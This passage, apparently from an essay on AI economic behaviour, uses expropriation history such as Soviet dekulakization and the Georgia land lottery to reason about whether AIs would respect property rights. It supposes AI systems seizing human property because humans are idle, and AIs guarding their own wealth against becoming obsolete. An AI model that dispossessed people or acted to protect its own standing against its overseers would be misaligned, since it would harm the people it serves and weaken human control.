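AIs might also worry more about seizures than foreign firms do. A multinational company that loses a factory in Argentina still has factories elsewhere, and it can insure against expropriation or demand a higher return for the risk. An AI whose entire savings depended on one worldwide property system could do much less to protect itself.

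The most important difference is that in most of these cases, owners outside the targeted group could be confident that they would stay outside it. A white planter would not become black, and a British energy company was unlikely to become Spanish. If other AIs had seized human property because humans were idle, an AI that expected to become obsolete could not be as confident that it would never be in the targeted group.

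The Soviet campaign against richer peasants, or kulaks, shows how owners may behave when they could fall into the targeted group. Stalin announced at the end of 1929 that the state would eliminate the kulaks as a class, but the term had no settled definition. Local officials had quotas to fill and could denounce a poor peasant who resisted as a kulak's accomplice. Many peasants sold or slaughtered their animals to avoid looking rich. According to Nove, the number of cattle fell from 70.5 million in 1928 to 38.4 million in 1933.

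Fear of the label caused only part of this loss. The state was also forcing most other peasants into collective farms, so many killed animals they expected to lose anyway, and other animals starved for lack of fodder. Still, peasants who could not tell whether they would be targeted destroyed their own wealth to be safe, while white Georgians, who knew they would not be targeted, entered a lottery for the victims' land.
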